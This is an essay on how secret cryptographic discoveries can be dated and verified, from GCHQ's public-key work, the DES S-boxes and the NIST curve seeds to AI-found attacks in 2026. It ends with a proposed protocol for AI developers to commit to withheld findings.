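Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces spent heavily on delivering keys. In 1969, the British military asked James Ellis to look into the problem. He worked for CESG, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that protected British communications. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought a shared secret was obviously necessary, so nobody looked for an alternative. He changed his mind when he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a telephone system in which the receiving end adds noise to the line and later subtracts it, so an eavesdropper hears only noise even though the speakers share no key.

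In January 1970, Ellis proved that encrypted text could in principle work the same way. His proof uses three tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The receiver picks a secret number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry, *x*, to the sender. The sender looks up *x* and the message in the second table, which gives the encrypted text. The receiver looks up that text and *k* in the third table, which gives back the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from *x* to *k*. Tables of that size are impossible to build, and Ellis did not know enough number theory to find a formula that could replace them.

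Clifford Cocks did. He joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a degree in mathematics and heard about the idea some six weeks later. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, quotes him as saying that he needed no more than half an hour. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, describes the method, which works like this with small numbers:

1. The receiver multiplies two secret primes, 5 and 7, and announces the product, 35.
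2. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power 35 and divides by 35. The remainder is 18.
3. The receiver raises 18 to the power 11 and divides by 35. The remainder is 2, the original message.

The receiver finds the 11 by calculating (5 − 1)(7 − 1) = 24 and looking for a number that, when multiplied by 35, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 24. An eavesdropper would have to factor 35 first, which is easy here but not with primes hundreds of digits long. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, which is the same method except that the receiver can choose the power the sender uses.

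Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, thought this was too good to be true. He spent five hours at home, against the agency's rules, looking for a flaw and came up with a different method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes this method, in which the message is sent three times while each side adds and then removes its own encryption. Later he found a simpler way for two people to agree on a key. They start from a public number *x* and pick secret numbers *a* and *b*. One divides *x*<sup>*a*</sup> by a large public number and sends the remainder, and the other does the same with *x*<sup>*b*</sup>. Each can then calculate the remainder for *x*<sup>*ab*</sup>, which serves as the key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this key exchange in November 1976.

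| Discovery | GCHQ document | First publication elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| Method based on factoring | 20 November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 |

The evidence for the usual 1974 date of Williamson's key exchange is thinner than for the dates of the other two discoveries. Cocks (2008) places it in autumn 1974 but agrees that Williamson did not write it up until August 1976. By then, an earlier paper by Diffie and Hellman had been circulating for months. According to Cocks, it introduced the general idea without giving an example, so Williamson could not have taken the method from it.

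### The papers GCHQ released

CESG put Ellis's history online in December 1997, a few weeks after his death. He had written it in 1987, but the agency had kept it internal. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997) quotes CESG's explanation that it released the history because Cocks was about to give a talk on a problem related to RSA. Singh writes that under the old policy, Cocks would have had to lie if anyone in the audience asked whether he had invented RSA. Managers had considered an announcement in 1984 but dropped the idea during the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. The method itself had been public since 1977, so for the next twenty years the secrecy mainly hid the history of its discovery.

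Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reports that CESG released six papers written between 1970 and 1987 but would not supply original copies. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", because nobody could rule out that the agency had improved the wording or the dates. Williamson wrote in January 1974 that Cocks's method transmits two bits for every bit of the message, which looks odd because nothing in the released version of Cocks's note doubles a message's length. Williamson may simply have counted the product of the primes, which the receiver has to send first.

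According to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016), the agency later published two declassified papers by Ellis to accompany a speech by its director. Both were scans. The scan of the 1970 proof matches the retyped text apart from formatting and small copying errors, which makes tampering less likely, although the scans came from the agency whose claim they support.

Some evidence came from outside GCHQ. Diffie had heard a rumour about the British work, so he visited Ellis in September 1982 and asked how he had invented public-key cryptography. Ellis replied that he did not know how much he should say, but that Diffie's side had done much more with it. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) notes that a secret 1986 review by the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, already cited the three men. This evidence shows that GCHQ did not invent the story in 1997, but it can't confirm that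 the British were first, because none of it is older than 1976.

The papers also contain admissions that a forger would have had little reason to include. In one, Williamson wrote, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", and said he needed help from someone who knew more number theory. But GCHQ did have something to gain from recognition. One of its officials told Singh that by 1984 it wanted to win the confidence of new government customers. On balance, GCHQ's claim is very probably true, and Campbell reports that Diffie and other leading cryptographers accepted it in substance. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, made a similar claim for the NSA but never produced documents. Campbell considers his claim unsubstantiated and suspects that the NSA got the idea from the British.

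Historians now usually say that the discovery was made twice. Diffie (1999), in *Of riddles wrapped in Enigmas*, wrote that the British started earlier, finished later and discovered slightly different things, so who came first depends on the rules for priority. In The New York Times (1997), Hellman compared such ideas to gold nuggets lying in a forest, but pointed out that he had shared his with everyone. The methods still carry the Americans' names. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography* describes plaques from the engineering institute IEEE that credit Ellis, Cocks and Williamson. An NSA tribute wrongly credits Ellis with the factoring method that Cocks discovered.

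Later recognition could not recover the discovery's commercial value. Williamson had wanted GCHQ to publish in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers overruled him.

### The unexplained tables in DES

The second case left much better evidence, though unintentionally. In 1975, the US government published the design of the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher that IBM had developed with advice from the NSA. DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in sixteen rounds. Each round uses eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM and the NSA would not fully explain how they had chosen the numbers in these tables. Hellman and colleagues found patterns in the numbers that did not look random, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there. A Senate committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the NSA had found no statistical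 or mathematical weakness in the cipher, but the evidence behind the committee's summary stayed classified.

In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to attack ciphers, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of chosen messages that differ in the same few bits. In the cipher's S-boxes (substitution tables), some input differences produce certain output differences more often than others. The attacker uses this unevenness to work out the most likely path of a difference through the cipher's rounds. Then, for each possible value of part of the last round's key, the attacker counts the encrypted pairs that appear to have followed that path. With enough pairs, the correct value gives the highest count.

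DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir needed about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen plaintexts to break all sixteen rounds, which would mean getting the victim to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of messages. They estimated that about 2<sup>21</sup>, or two million, would be enough with random S-boxes. Just reordering the existing S-boxes could reduce the number to 2<sup>38</sup>.

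Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and given away an American advantage.

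Coppersmith was writing four years after Biham and Shamir, so his word alone would have been weak evidence, but he also published the rules, which anyone could check against tables in print since 1975. Under one rule, if two inputs to an S-box differ in exactly one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. An S-box has 192 such pairs of inputs, and a random pair of outputs satisfies the rule only 11 times out of 16, so a table filled at random would almost never satisfy it for all of them. The published S-boxes thus worked like a commitment, which Coppersmith opened by publishing the rules.

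We cannot tell from the tables whose knowledge it was. IBM's people disagreed about how much the NSA had contributed, and according to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes. The tables also don't prove that the designers told the whole truth about the cipher. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published another kind of attack, linear cryptanalysis, which DES resists less well. This suggests that the designers either did not know of it or did not think it worth guarding against. Critics had been wrong about the S-boxes, but their worry about the key was justified. According to the same NSA history, the agency pressed for a shorter key, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying one key after another.

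### The seeds of the NIST curves

The third secret was the origin of a few numbers. In 2000, the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves for cryptography, including some of the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*).

Nearly every value of *b* should be safe, but an agency that secretly knew how to attack a few rare curves could have picked a *b* that gives one of them. To prevent this, the standard derives *b* by hashing a 20-byte number called a seed, so nobody could choose *b* directly. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them, and it could still have tried one seed after another until one produced a weak curve.

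In the 1990s, supporters of RSA claimed that the NSA had put a back door in a competing signature method, according to Koblitz and Menezes in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that such suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA did plant a back door in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

In 2014, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that Solinas remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He had forgotten the exact words, and so had the colleague who wrote the code. In 2019, NIST told the security engineer Steve Weis that it had no relevant documents, according to his request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Solinas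 died in early 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

A Claude model at Anthropic found it in October 2026. There was no joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

1. Start drand48, an ordinary random number generator, with the current time in seconds.
2. Take its output twenty bytes at a time and treat each group as a possible seed.
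3. Reject any seed that does not give a valid curve.

For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced. Valsorda confirmed the result with a program he wrote himself.

A coincidence is extremely unlikely. The generator has 2<sup>48</sup> internal states, so it can produce at most 2<sup>48</sup> of the 2<sup>160</sup> possible seeds. A seed chosen at random in some other way would have at most one chance in 2<sup>112</sup> of being among them. The clock reading is weaker evidence of when someone made the curve, because a person can type any time into the program, but it agrees with the year Solinas remembered.

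The procedure also limits how much the NSA could have cheated. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allows the agency any of the first sixteen suitable curves for each second, which gives it about a billion choices, or 2<sup>30</sup>. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it would have needed about 2<sup>70</sup> choices, a trillion times as many. The NSA could still have found a weak curve if the weakness affected one curve in a million. But public researchers would have had to miss a flaw that common for more than 25 years, which Koblitz and Menezes had long found implausible.

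The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that the origin of one seed for another family of curves is still unknown.

### What a commitment would have changed

If GCHQ had left a sealed copy of Cocks's note with a notary in 1973, Field could have compared it with the text on the website. A sealed copy of Williamson's key exchange from autumn 1974 would have been even more useful, since no released document supports that date. An envelope with a neutral title would have revealed nothing to a foreign agency. Publicly claiming to have found a way to encrypt without a shared secret would have been much riskier, because people had not looked for one while they believed it was impossible. Cocks found a method within half an hour of learning Ellis's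 idea, although his colleagues had known the idea for three years without finding one.

IBM and the NSA could each have deposited a sealed packet in 1975 giving their reasons for the design of the DES S-boxes. Opening both packets in 1990 would have shown which of them had known about differential cryptanalysis. The packets would not have calmed critics in the meantime, and a designer who had hidden a back door would probably not have mentioned it in one. Announcing that the packets described a new attack would also have encouraged other countries to look for it. But secrecy also harmed the public, because designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that differential cryptanalysis could break, such as FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987.

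The NSA would probably have lost nothing by publishing its recipe for the curve seeds. Even a sealed note would have been more reliable than Solinas's memory. He was honest, but people went looking for a sentence he remembered that did not exist. A note written afterwards could not have proved that the agency hadn't tried a million clock readings and kept the best. To rule that out, the NSA would have had to publish the program first and then start it with a number nobody could predict, such as the result of a later public lottery.

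Someone who keeps a discovery secret but wants credit later has to deposit the evidence before anyone else publishes, and can't know how long that will take. Ellis's idea stayed unpublished for about six years and Cocks's method for less than three and a half. Outsiders took about sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, and the origin of the seeds took 29. Google's quantum circuits stayed secret for two months.

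## Why proof that a result exists is not proof that it is dangerous

Historians who read GCHQ's papers want to know who had an idea first. People who hear that a company is keeping an attack secret want to know whether they are in danger. A dated document largely answers the historians, but it is only the first step in an argument that the finding is dangerous:

| Step | What can support it | What a sceptic can reply |
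|---|---|---|
| A dated document exists | A timestamped hash or a sealed deposit | The file may be empty or nonsense |
| It reports a real result | A live challenge, a zero-knowledge proof, or an expert who reads it | The proof may cover a weaker claim than the announcement makes |
| The result holds outside the test | Trials on real systems or with real people | The test was easier than the real task |
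| It gives someone an ability they lacked | A comparison with the methods attackers already have | Somebody already had it, or has a cheaper way to do the same thing |
| Existing defences would not stop it | A survey of the systems in use | The survey is out of date or misses a defence |
| The finding is therefore dangerous | A judgement about who would use it and what they could damage | People who could use it may not want to, or the damage may be small |

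The argument can fail at any step. Blondlot's packets on N-rays had genuine dates, but the rays did not exist.

Hashes, timestamps and sealed deposits support only the claim that a dated document exists. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that the result is real. A proof of inference, such as the one Anthropic introduced in November, shows only that a particular model produced a response. Fresh test questions give some evidence that a model's ability extends beyond the test, as long as the company has not gamed the test. To establish that the finding is dangerous, an outsider also needs evidence about the conditions in which somebody would use it.

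### Three real attacks without victims

The two attacks that Anthropic announced in July 2026 were real advances that gave criminals nothing to exploit. The first was on HAWK, a signature scheme that is a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours, with roughly $100,000 in model use. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

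The second attack, on a version of AES cut from ten rounds to seven, was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. But it builds on work that assumes the attacker can get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a million billion years.

Anthropic also described a preliminary attack on a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, reduced from 24 rounds to 13. It recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needed 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of messages. Maria could easily prove that she had an attack like this one by recovering keys that Tom picked, but he would still have no reason to worry about his own devices, because the full cipher has 24 rounds.

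A convincing demonstration that an attack exists does not show that the attack is dangerous. Some attacks are both easy to prove and dangerous: one that runs quickly is easier to prove than one that exists only on paper, and it is also more dangerous if anybody uses the target. The AES result was much harder to establish than the LEA one. Mythos took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Neither attack works on the full version of its cipher.

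### Novices in a laboratory

Similarly, AI models do well on written biology questions, but this does not prove that they would let a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

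The trial doesn't prove that AI help is useless. So few people in either group finished that it could have missed a substantial effect. It also tested beginners, and people with some training might benefit more. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

Somebody has to run such trials, because even a flawless zero-knowledge proof of a model's score on a biology exam would have been the same whether the novices succeeded or failed.

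### Facts that are not in the document

Suppose Maria had sealed the HAWK attack in 2026 instead of publishing it. In one future, NIST rejects HAWK and nobody uses it. In another, NIST approves the smallest version and banks adopt it by 2032. Her document, its hash and any proof that the attack works are identical in both futures, but only in the second could a thief use the attack to forge a bank's signature.

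Severity is a function *S*(*d*, *w*) of the document *d* and the state of the world *w*. A commitment fixes *d*, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that *d* has some property. If the same *d* is harmless in one world and disastrous in another, Tom can't determine which world he lives in by testing *d* alone.

Maria could try to prove something about the browsers people actually use. A browser company might sign a list of the versions its customers run, and she could prove that her attack works on the most common one. This would be useful evidence that the attack affects real people, but Tom would have to trust the company's list, and it would not show which customers have other protection. The proof would also remain valid after everyone had updated their browsers.

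Showing that an attack gives someone a new ability is even harder, because that depends on what other people know and are keeping secret. When Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, they could not have proved that it was new to the NSA, which already knew about it. An attacker may also have an easier method. A thief who can trick an employee into revealing a password has little use for a mathematical attack that takes a month on a supercomputer.

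### What outsiders learned in December 2026

In late November 2026, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He said he had heard this from multiple reliable sources. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how Elon Musk and others amplified the story until it became a rumour about factoring large numbers, which would threaten RSA.

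On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper described new ways for a quantum computer to attack those standards, and the other three supported their security. A day later, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Outsiders could judge the attack's severity that quickly because they could read the paper.

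On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It revealed that AI companies had told the government about withheld discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and it described a "significant threat". On the same day, it joined two other agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Garrett (2026) says in *What do we do with keys?* that some people took the NSA to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended.

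Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, gave the clearest confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he said the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

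On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries the NSA referred to. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so repairing a few programs would not remove them. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

The statement contained no hash and mentioned no sealed deposit or zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's ledger was no substitute, since it covers flaws in open-source software and its November version predates the announcement. People outside the companies and governments had to rely on testimony.

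### Clues in the official advice

The officials' testimony was good evidence that the discovery was real. The NSA has expert codebreakers, and a company that brought them an invented attack would risk quick exposure. The British confirmation adds less than a second opinion normally would, because Whitehouse did not say whether his staff had checked the result. The two companies made their discoveries separately and did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they did, each result supports the other, but somebody else is also more likely to find it.

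Outsiders also inferred a good deal from the NSA's instructions. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, worked through them on the day they appeared:

- The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. That includes the widely used P-256, whose keys are 256 bits long.
- It also listed systems based on pairings, most of which use curves of about the same strength.
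- It did not list RSA, and it accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary replacements.
- It allowed "hybrid" key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one. It had previously advised against this, so it seemed to be in a hurry.

He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only if somebody had also made great progress in building quantum computers.

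Garrett, who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, was more cautious. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so a curve that isn't on its approved list isn't necessarily insecure. But he too found part of the advice slightly odd.

The testimony about RSA was less consistent. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, had received a confidential briefing. In a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not cracked RSA-2048, which is used in online finance. These accounts could both be right if the research weakened RSA without breaking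 it, or if Prince wanted people to replace RSA anyway because a quantum computer could break it.

This guesswork shows how hard it is to warn people without giving away the secret. The NSA had to tell operators which systems to replace, and from that Valsorda identified a likely target within hours. By 5 December, Cook (2026) was asking in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong 256-bit elliptic curves would be if the rumours were true.

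### What the testimony left open

Nobody outside the companies and governments knew how much computing the attack needed. The blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 4 December 2026) answered "*No idea*" when it asked how badly the curve was weakened, and noted that there was no public paper. The amount of computing matters because an attack that takes an hour on a laptop would be useful to any thief, whereas one that takes a year in a large data centre might be useful only to a government with a few valuable targets. Valsorda thought that the phrase "immediate and widespread" could mean the attack was barely practical and few organisations could afford it. Whitehouse's remark that it would remain "the domain of national security" fits that reading.

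It was also unclear whether the attack gave governments anything new. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already had an expensive attack on 256-bit curves and spoke up only because AI models could now rediscover it. This is speculation, and Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was new counts against it, though he may not know everything the NSA knows. If Wang is right, the main danger is that other governments will gain an ability the US government already had.

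The evidence on defences was better but still incomplete. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. That is reassuring for new messages, but it doesn't protect older ones that an adversary has recorded and hopes to decrypt later. The NSA says such recording is already happening. The figure also doesn't cover the digital signatures that prove a website or software update is genuine. Valsorda points out that these are secure only once a system has stopped trusting every vulnerable key.

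Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit curve, fell sharply, although bloomingbit noted that there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to recover the private keys of wallets. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses hours after the warning.

A published hash would not have settled any of this. In December, people wanted to know which keys to replace and how soon, and they depended on officials who had read the document to tell them.

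### Promises that are costly for bluffers

The companies provided one piece of evidence that did not depend only on their word. They announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. A company that had made up the discovery would have to disrupt its own engineers' work to keep up the pretence. This evidence is only moderately strong, since quantum computers meant both companies had to make the change eventually, and outsiders cannot see most of their internal systems.

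A commitment can work in the same way if the author gives up control over when it opens. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Maria really has the attack she describes and a 70 per cent chance that she is bluffing. She then agrees to a fixed date on which the document will open without her help. A bluffer would be reluctant to accept, because everyone would see an empty or worthless file on that day. If honest claimants are five times as likely as bluffers to accept, Tom should multiply his odds by five:

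(30 / 70) × 5 = 150 / 70, which is a probability of 150 / 220 ≈ 68%.

A bare hash has almost no such effect because a bluffer can produce one with no effort. If 90 per cent of honest claimants and 85 per cent of bluffers would publish one, seeing one raises Tom's belief only from 30 to about 31 per cent.

He can also learn from a refusal. Suppose half of honest claimants and a tenth of bluffers would accept a fixed date, which again gives a ratio of five. If Maria refuses, his belief should fall to about 19 per cent.

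The factor of five is an assumption, and there is reason to expect a lower one for the most dangerous findings, which would make acceptance weaker evidence in those cases. An honest person with a dangerous attack has good reason to refuse a fixed date, because hospitals and banks may not be ready by then. If only 15 per cent of such people would accept, compared with 10 per cent of bluffers, Maria's acceptance would raise Tom's belief to just 39 per cent.

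The date for opening the file also has to be close enough to deter bluffing. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) shows billboards in Times Square on 19 November, the day of Anthropic's initial public offering. A promise to open a file in 2036 would do little to discourage a newly listed company from exaggerating its discoveries to raise its share price.

A fixed date also does little to weed out honest mistakes. Blondlot believed in N-rays and would probably have agreed to one without hesitation.

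Even a strong signal that the attack exists has a limited effect on Tom's estimate of the danger. Suppose he gives a real attack a one-in-two chance of working outside the test. If it works, he gives it the same chance of offering someone a new ability, and if it does that, the same chance of getting past existing defences. The chance of all three is one in eight. When Maria accepts the fixed date, his estimate that the attack exists and meets all three conditions rises from about 4 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent. Proof that she has the attack would raise it only to 12.5 per cent, and he would still have to consider whether anyone would use it. Good evidence that most systems have no defence could double that figure, but it would have to come from people who know what those systems are running.

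## How an AI developer could commit to a withheld finding and reveal it

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026, they gave outsiders nothing to check later. A developer that wants to keep a finding secret and still be accountable for it could follow eight steps. Each step is in use somewhere or follows from a published proposal, but no AI developer appears to combine them all. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines signatures, outside timestamps and a Merkle log, but in a system for recording what AI agents do.

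| Step | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the finding in a fixed format | The developer seals something vague and decides later what it meant | Anthropic has a fixed format for software flaws, with no field for what would refute the finding |
| 2. Add random salts | Outsiders guess the contents and test their guesses | Standard in cryptography, but missing from Anthropic's format |
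| 3. Sign the record | Somebody else claims the finding, or the developer disowns it | Part of *NovaFabric*; Anthropic doesn't mention it |
| 4. Get timestamps from two outside parties | The developer backdates the finding | Adams and colleagues suggested two authorities, and such services are on sale |
| 5. Enter the hash in a ledger with a public count | The developer shows only its successes | Anthropic has a ledger, but without a Merkle tree |
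| 6. Let named experts review the record in confidence | An empty or mistaken file passes for a discovery | Outside firms review some of Anthropic's software flaws |
| 7. Set an opening date and rules for extending it | The record stays sealed forever | Anthropic sets deadlines for software flaws |
| 8. Publish the result of every opening | People remember the hits and forget the misses | Anthropic does this in part |

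### Writing and sealing the record

The record needs at least four fields: the method, the evidence, the predicted severity and a test that would refute the finding. The test is an addition to Anthropic's format, borrowed from medical trials, whose sponsors say in advance what they will measure. Anthropic writes "null" in any field it does not know or does not want to commit to. That is sensible for a software flaw whose severity nobody has assessed yet, but a bluffer could write "null" in every field, so these four should be compulsory. Anthropic's rule for revised ratings is worth copying: if an outside firm changes its severity rating after the sealing, the published page shows the new rating beside the sealed one.

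The developer can hash each field separately and then hash the list of results, which lets it reveal the severity prediction while the method stays sealed. Each field needs its own salt, since a severity rating alone would be easy to guess. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, also commits to sensitive values separately so that an operator can disclose them later. The developer signs the record before hashing it. If the finding is an attack on a signature scheme, the developer has to sign with a different scheme.

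The two timestamps should come from services that are unlikely to fail together, such as a qualified provider in the EU and the Bitcoin blockchain. The developer's own records are not enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that a log kept by the party it records may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust that party.

### Thirteen hashes for one entry

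Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each a hash of 64 bytes. To check that a particular entry is on the list, a reader has to download all of them, about 470 kilobytes. A Merkle tree would make this much shorter. Twelve levels have room for 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 entries, which is too few, and thirteen have room for 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192. A proof of membership therefore takes 13 hashes, one for each level, or

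13 × 64 = 832 bytes.

*Right to History* (2026) cites a much larger log, of 80 million events, that needs about three kilobytes of proof.

The proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but not how many other entries the tree has, so the developer should sign the number of entries together with the root. As with other transparency logs, outsiders also have to save the roots.

A large ledger also provides cover, because a sealed attack on a major cipher looks the same as a sealed minor bug.

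### Review and opening

The reviewers should publish a signed statement of what they tested and where they disagreed. They should quote the entry's hash in it, so that nobody can later claim they read a different document. Anthropic has six outside firms that reproduce software flaws and rate their severity. If the reviewers have to test a secret model with secret questions, they can use an enclave. In the design by Trask and colleagues, no code runs until both sides approve it. Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

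Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is a useful starting point for setting the opening date. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also reserves the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances and to explain the change "as appropriate". That is too loose for a finding nobody else can see. A panel of outsiders who hold pieces of the key, like the one suggested earlier for timed release, should decide on extensions instead.

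After a record is opened, the ledger should show whether the finding was right, wrong or overrated. It should also show which records are overdue. Unlike in Anthropic's ledger, withdrawn records should open on the same schedule as the others, unless the reviewers agree that opening them would be dangerous.

### An invented finding, from sealing to opening

Suppose that Maria leads security research at Larkspur, an invented AI developer. Its newest model breaks Corvid, an invented cipher that protects wireless commands to hospital infusion pumps. She writes the record:

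- Method: the attack program and an explanation of why it works.
- Evidence: twenty keys that the program recovered in tests.
- Predicted severity: high, because one graphics processor can recover a key in six hours and two million pumps are exposed.
- Refuted if: independent testers who run the program on ten fresh keys recover fewer than nine, with a day for each key.

On 5 March 2027, Maria seals the record as entry 7,349 in Larkspur's ledger, with 1 September as its opening date. Three days later, she warns the pump makers and the government's cybersecurity agency. Larkspur, the agency and a hospital association each choose one reviewer. In April, the reviewers pick ten fresh keys, and the program recovers all of them. But they find that only 400,000 pumps have the wireless link switched on, so they lower the severity to medium.

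The pump makers need more time, so the panel grants one extension. On 1 December, Maria publishes the record and its salts. Tom checks the hash, the two timestamps and the 13 hashes that place the entry in the ledger.

| Stage | The public knows | The reviewers know | The government knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing, 5 March | A hash, its timestamps, the opening date and the number of entries | The same as the public | The same as the public |
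| Warning, 8 March | Nothing new | Nothing new | The cipher, the pumps and how to switch off the link |
| Review, April | Three named experts confirmed a real attack of medium severity | The whole record | The reviewers' full report |
| Extension, 1 September | The new date, and that repairs are taking longer than planned | How many pumps still need an update | The same as the reviewers |
| Opening, 1 December | The whole record, and that Maria overestimated the exposed pumps fivefold | Whether the published record is the one they read | The whole record |

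Tom has to trust the reviewers from April to December. After that, he or anyone with the right skills can check their work.

### Ways to defeat the protocol

A bluffer can seal an empty file as easily as a real one. The protocol doesn't prevent this, but the bluff could last much less time because the reviewers would notice within weeks. If Larkspur refused a review, Tom should give the entry no more weight than a bare hash.

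It does much less against a developer that hides bad findings. If a test shows that Larkspur's model can help people make poisons and nobody records the result, the ledger still looks complete. The guarantee in *NovaFabric* likewise does not cover a run that never entered the log. Larkspur could reduce the problem by sealing the plan for each test before running it, and an auditor could compare the plans with the company's computing bills. Employees may still be the best source of information about hidden findings. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a recommendation that the EU's AI Office set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets.

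Reviewers may also be too friendly to the company that pays them or gives them access, so Larkspur chooses only one of the three. Their verdict is signed and tied to the hash, so a dishonest verdict could ruin their reputations when the commitment is opened. By then, though, the public might have relied on it for months.

If the attack leaks in May, the commitment won't protect patients, because publishing a program's hash doesn't stop a thief from running it. The panel should then reveal at least the information hospitals need to defend themselves ahead of schedule. Anthropic's policy for software flaws similarly shortens its timeline to a target of seven days once attackers are exploiting a flaw.

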